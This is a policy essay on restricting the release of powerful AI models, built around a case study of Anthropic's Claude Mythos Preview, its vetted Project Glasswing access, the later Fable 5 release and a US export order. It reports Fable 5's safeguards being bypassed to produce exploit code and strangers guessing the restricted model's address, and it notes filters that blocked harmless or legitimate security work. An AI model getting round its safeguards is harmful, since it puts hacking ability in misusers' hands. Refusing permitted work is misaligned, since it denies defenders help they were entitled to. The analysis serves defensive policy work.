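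Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, gives defenders time and lets the developer look for misuse before releasing more. Tse and colleagues describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security companies tested it first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages gave those companies a head start but did not stop misusers willing to wait for the weights.

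Vetted access means giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. A biology project shows how it can be combined with delay. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began to ask whether AI protein-design tools could disguise a known toxin. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests, and computer tests showed that redesigned toxins could get past it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team worked in confidence with those companies and with biosecurity organisations for ten months, and published only after the companies had widely adopted improved software.

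*Science* had rejected an earlier version because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. The team solved this by publishing the paper and giving the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, which sorts them into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want access state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts decides on each request, and those it approves sign agreements that include a duty of secrecy. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently and set rules for releasing material once the danger has passed.

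The project had unusual advantages. Only a few companies needed the fix, software could deliver it, and few scientists needed the withheld data, so a committee could consider each application. The team also didn't try to keep out people who could easily have done the same work, reasoning that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes Jake Beal, who worked on the improved software, as saying there was nevertheless "no reason to offer an open door to people on the outside". His remark is a sensible version of "they will get it anyway", because it distinguishes people who could get the information themselves from those who couldn't.

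Computer security has too many legitimate users for a committee to vet each one. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, checks individuals' identities automatically. By April it was being expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Users who pass further checks can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI may restrict this version where it cannot see how customers use it. OpenAI favours automatic criteria because it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". For Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic chose the organisations itself.

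Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell. OpenAI expanded the programme in August. A hospital can now benefit from the model through its supplier without passing any checks itself, which partly answers the argument for openness. The arrangement also makes each supplier a more attractive target, since a thief who takes over its account gets a model that refuses fewer requests.

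Vetting should work far better against amateurs than against states, which can set up a company that looks legitimate. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetted access would cut the lowest tier's exposure to 0.1% of its level under public hosted access, but the highest tier's only to 9%. Their total then falls from $67.9 billion a year to about $0.32 billion. Professional gangs that attack large companies account for roughly half of the remainder, compared with about a quarter before, so criminals skilled enough to pass the checks become the main problem.

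Those percentages are guesses, which Anterola and colleagues treat as targets for an audit. They estimate that a company would have to cut overall exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year. The company would need to measure how often its identity checks accept impostors, how often users jailbreak the model and how often thieves take over accounts. Reporting only the number of approved defenders would not show that its scheme keeps anyone out.

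Tiered openness applies the same reasoning to models instead of users, so that a model's measured danger determines how freely people can get it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes stricter checks on users for riskier tools, balanced against fair access for scientists. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

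Tse and colleagues propose three zones. In the green zone a developer publishes the weights, in the yellow zone it uses staged release, vetted access or hosting, and in the red zone it suspends the release. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its safeguards.

Tiered openness needs reliable tests, and mistakes in the green zone are permanent. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers can allow for this by testing a version retrained for misuse and by publishing only models that fall well short of the danger level. Tse and colleagues recommend both for open weights. Testing how often the ordinary version refuses is not enough, because misusers will run a modified one.

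### How restraint fails

Withholding often fails for reasons that a developer could have noticed before the release:

- The developer withholds the code, but the paper explains everything a competent team needs.
- A close substitute is already public, or another developer is about to publish one.
- The announcement gives the secret away, because it tells capable rivals that a cheap way to do something dangerous exists.
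- The developer fears one actor and withholds what another actor needs, for example by guarding the weights when its real worry is a state that can train its own model.
- Approved users lose control of their accounts or pass the material on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.
- The developer relies on a licence. A licence can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but a criminal or a foreign army can ignore it.
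- A defensive tool teaches attackers. Anyone who has a copy of a detector can keep changing a fake until the detector passes it, so the developer may need to restrict the detector as well as the model.
- Nobody uses the delay to prepare.
- The developer withholds so much that outsiders cannot check the work. Mistakes then survive, as do exaggerated claims of danger, which can make a product sound impressive.
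- The restriction has no end date. Honest researchers may go on filling in applications long after every serious adversary has the result, unless someone has the job of reviewing the decision and the power to lift it.

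## A worked decision on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Enough has happened since then to compare the decision with its results.

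### What Anthropic withheld and what it published

Anthropic kept the weights, training code, data and training method of Claude Mythos Preview to itself, as it does with every Claude model. It also withheld hosted access from the public, which is unusual for a company that makes its money selling such access. Withholding access shut out people who would have misused the model through an ordinary account and rivals who would have collected its answers for distillation.

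Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Cloudflare, an internet company in the programme, the partners' version lacked the extra safeguards of public models, though it still refused some legitimate research requests.

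Anthropic did disclose that a model could do this, along with test results and a few sample findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets it prove later that it knew of a flaw without revealing the flaw now.

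Anthropic also outlined how it had used the model. A rival that doubted whether general-purpose models could do serious security research learned that they could, and roughly how. OpenAI probably learned little from this, because it released GPT-5.5, which was also strong at hacking, in the same month.

In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a programmer tested other models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and suspected that Anthropic restricted the model because it was too expensive to offer widely, rather than for the reason it gave. The price fits that suspicion, since Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens once their credits ran out, against $10 for the public model it released two months later. But a high price would have kept most customers away even without a list of approved partners, so cost doesn't explain the whole decision.

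### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Attackers need both, and the evidence for the two is very different.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Sceptics had argued that the two models were level, partly because an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several of the older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

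AISI's results are consistent with this. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed AISI's other simulation. Neither network had active defenders.

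The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. The best counter-example is curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. After its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

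### What AISLE and Vidoc Security tested

Two security companies soon reported that public models could find some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Withholding Mythos Preview may therefore have kept little from anyone, depending on how much help those models received.

AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, used small, cheap models, several of them open-weight. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company extracted the single function containing the flaw, described its role in the program and asked each model to assess it. The models had no tools and did not search the surrounding code. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Most failed on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully.

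A reader then asked whether the models could tell when the flaw was gone. AISLE ran six of them on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but three of the others reported a flaw in every run. Those three models' success on the original function is therefore weak evidence that they can detect flaws, because a model that reports a flaw in all code would also have passed that test.

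Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of two stronger models that anyone could pay to use, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers gave each model the file containing the flaw. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent searched each section and could consult other files. The models therefore had to find the flaw within the file, but not the file itself. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's exploits.

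A third company, Semgrep, ran a harder test on two of the same flaws. It gave five models a whole file and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026).

| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, eight small or open models | The faulty function alone, with an explanation of its context | All found the FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
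| Vidoc Security, two closed models | The faulty file, which the model itself divided up for searching | Both found the flaws in FreeBSD and Botan, a cryptography library; only Opus 4.6 found OpenBSD's; both fell short on FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library |
| Semgrep, three closed and two open models | The faulty file, in one request | None reliably found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw |
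| Semgrep, same models | The faulty function alone | Much better, though still uneven |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. The model was the same, so the workflow around it probably made most of the difference, and any competent programmer could write a workflow like Vidoc's.

The tests still skipped the expensive part, which is searching for flaws without knowing where they are. Vidoc spent under $30 per file, but it knew which file to scan because Anthropic had told everyone where the flaws were. An attacker without that information might have to scan 10,000 files, which could cost up to $300,000, and then sort the real flaws from the false alarms. A capable group could afford that, but a low-skill misuser could not, and wouldn't know which alarms were real.

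Many readers nonetheless took AISLE's result as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models had been told where to look and what to look for. Fort himself had written that the experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

### Who was stopped, slowed or unaffected

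Withholding access hurt low-skill misusers the most, because they needed a tool that could do the whole job and no open-weight model in April could. It stopped them until at least August, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gave them an open-weight model that could build working exploits by itself. Even then they would have struggled. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked what the models produced.

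Anthropic slowed capable groups by withholding Mythos Preview, mainly because they could not use it to write exploits. They could already search for flaws with public models, as Vidoc did, although the service's owner might notice. AISLE had found more than 180 confirmed flaws since mid-2025 without relying on any one company's model. Writing reliable exploits still took scarce specialists, and seven months is a fair guess at the lead Anthropic was withholding. GPT-5.5 reduced the practical effect because it gave the public part of that lead in the same month.

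OpenAI was unaffected. The closed service denied Chinese laboratories a chance to distil the model, but Z.ai came close to matching it within about four months. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have been faster with access.

A strong state programme already employs some of the few people whom Anthropic still considered better than the model, so Mythos Preview would mainly have helped it find more flaws faster. The state could also try to steal the weights, though nobody has publicly reported a theft. Glasswing may have hurt these programmes more by repairing flaws than by withholding the model. If an intelligence service had been secretly using a 27-year-old flaw, a repair would end that use whatever models the service had.

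The first people to get past the barrier did not really belong to any of these groups. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private chat group devoted to unreleased AI models gained access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that they apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual pattern, and Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a third-party contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they were still using the model, though not for hacking, when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

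The intruders were apparently harmless hobbyists, but their success shows how weakly access to the model was protected outside Anthropic itself. Anthropic may have secured the weights against far stronger adversaries, yet one supplier's contractor was enough to let strangers use the model. Because the intruders had gained access but not the weights, Anthropic could still cut them off.

### What defenders did with the time

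By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers. Here the work slowed at every step.

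| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 |
| Those it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical ones that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked ones that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked ones that proved high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

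Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which was about 2% of the roughly 3,900 it expected its list to contain. The figures are early because most maintainers were still within the 90 days Anthropic gives them before publishing a flaw, and they probably leave out some repairs. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

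Even if Anthropic had sent all 530 reports in the six weeks since the announcement, reporting 3,900 at that pace would have taken nearly a year, but GLM-5.3 arrived in four months. The delay was therefore long enough for companies such as Mozilla, which repair and ship their own software, but too short for volunteers unless reporting sped up a great deal.

Companies also fixed flaws quickly with a weaker, public model. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They were fast mostly because they were fixing their own code. Much of the benefit attributed to Mythos Preview may have come from the publicity and free credits that persuaded organisations to look for flaws.

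Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June. In October the company replaced its single list with three levels of access for security professionals, which also cover newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Fable 5 and the export order

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, but on 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passes risky requests, including some about hacking, biology and distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At least 95% of sessions never triggered this, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), though Anthropic admitted that the filters would block some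 harmless work.

Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, produce code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. It also notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

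Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had reason to make the bypass look minor, but the government can easily test the claim. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could get from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

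On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

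The order would have been a poor response even to a serious bypass, because nationality does not distinguish the four classes of actor from one another. It cut off foreign banks and software companies along with foreign spies, and a spy could have used an American's stolen account.

### How near open-weight models had come

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the British and American tests in July, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.3 later came much closer but still trailed closed models by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

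Moonshot then chose not to close the gap as far as it could. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the data and training exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model introduced in October. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The reduction is modest, and the model still beat its predecessor. Someone with the missing data and enough skill could presumably restore some of the lost ability. But Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability, and the barrier around closed models may last longer if other open-weight developers do the same.

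Public closed models had meanwhile passed Mythos Preview at finding at least one kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find programs that fail to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. Mythos found 13.9% of these flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found only 6.7%, though it cost 17 cents a run. Semgrep sells tools for finding such flaws, and a test on one type of flaw is weak evidence about exploits, where Mythos Preview had its real lead.

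### Whether Anthropic should have decided alone

Bruce Schneier, a computer security writer, argues in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that decisions about releasing such models are more than one company's responsibility. Anthropic chose who would be protected first, and its named partners were all based in the United States. Starting with them made sense because they maintain software that billions of people use, but a foreign water company that was left out had no one to appeal to. Schneier expects regulation eventually and wants more transparency and information sharing in the meantime.

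In the June order, a government took the decision out of Anthropic's hands, and defenders were worse off, at least for 19 days. That is a reason to settle the rules before a crisis, which is close to Schneier's point about consultation, but not a reason to leave the choice to the company.

Anthropic could also have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April with strict safeguards, as OpenAI did with the somewhat weaker GPT-5.5. No disaster followed that release. Small companies and foreign defenders would have had a better model for ordinary work two months earlier. Fort worried that the story of a uniquely dangerous model would discourage organisations from using the good security tools they could already buy.

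But strict safeguards would have blocked much of the security work that made the model valuable to defenders, so a vetted group would have needed a separate version. The safeguards also weren't ready. Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch, and researchers still got past them within days, though only to reach something minor. The nine weeks of restriction seem justified to me given what Anthropic knew in April. The case for a much longer restriction would have been weak, because a public rival was already close and the pace of repairs depended on people, not on the model.

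### Signs that a barrier has fallen

After a decision like this, a developer should keep checking whether the barrier still stops each actor. Events are more reliable signs of this than scores are.

| Sign | Who is now past the barrier | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model does the whole harmful task without hints | Capable groups first, then low-skill misusers | GLM-5.3 could build exploits by itself from August |
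| A rival sells access to a comparable model | Anyone who can get round the rival's safeguards | GPT-5.5 came close in April |
| Strangers use the restricted model | Whoever they are, and whoever they share it with | A chat group got in on the first day |
| A bypass unlocks something weaker public models cannot do | Anyone who learns the method | Amazon's bypass did not, by Anthropic's account |
| The task becomes cheap enough for the actor's budget | Groups that lacked money rather than skill | With GLM-5.3, one attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 after preparation |
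| Someone restores an ability that a developer removed from an open model | Everyone who downloads the new version | A retrained Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the one to look for |
| Ordinary public models overtake the restricted one | Every paying customer, within the safeguards | Opus 5 passed it on one type of flaw |

Some apparent signs are misleading. A matching benchmark score may mean only that the test has become too easy, as happened when GPT-5.5 seemed level with Mythos Preview. A replication counts only if the models had to find the flaw in a large body of code without being told where it was, and the researchers reported false alarms as well as successes. If the replication is of an exploit, the exploit should also work.

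Before announcing the restriction, the developer should write down, for each actor, what test result would show that the restriction no longer stops them, and who will run the test. Monthly checks are reasonable when open-weight models trail by only a few months. When the restriction stops working against an actor, the developer should first warn the defenders who were relying on it, such as volunteers whose software still has unrepaired flaws. The developer can then lift the restriction for honest users, unless it still stops another actor.
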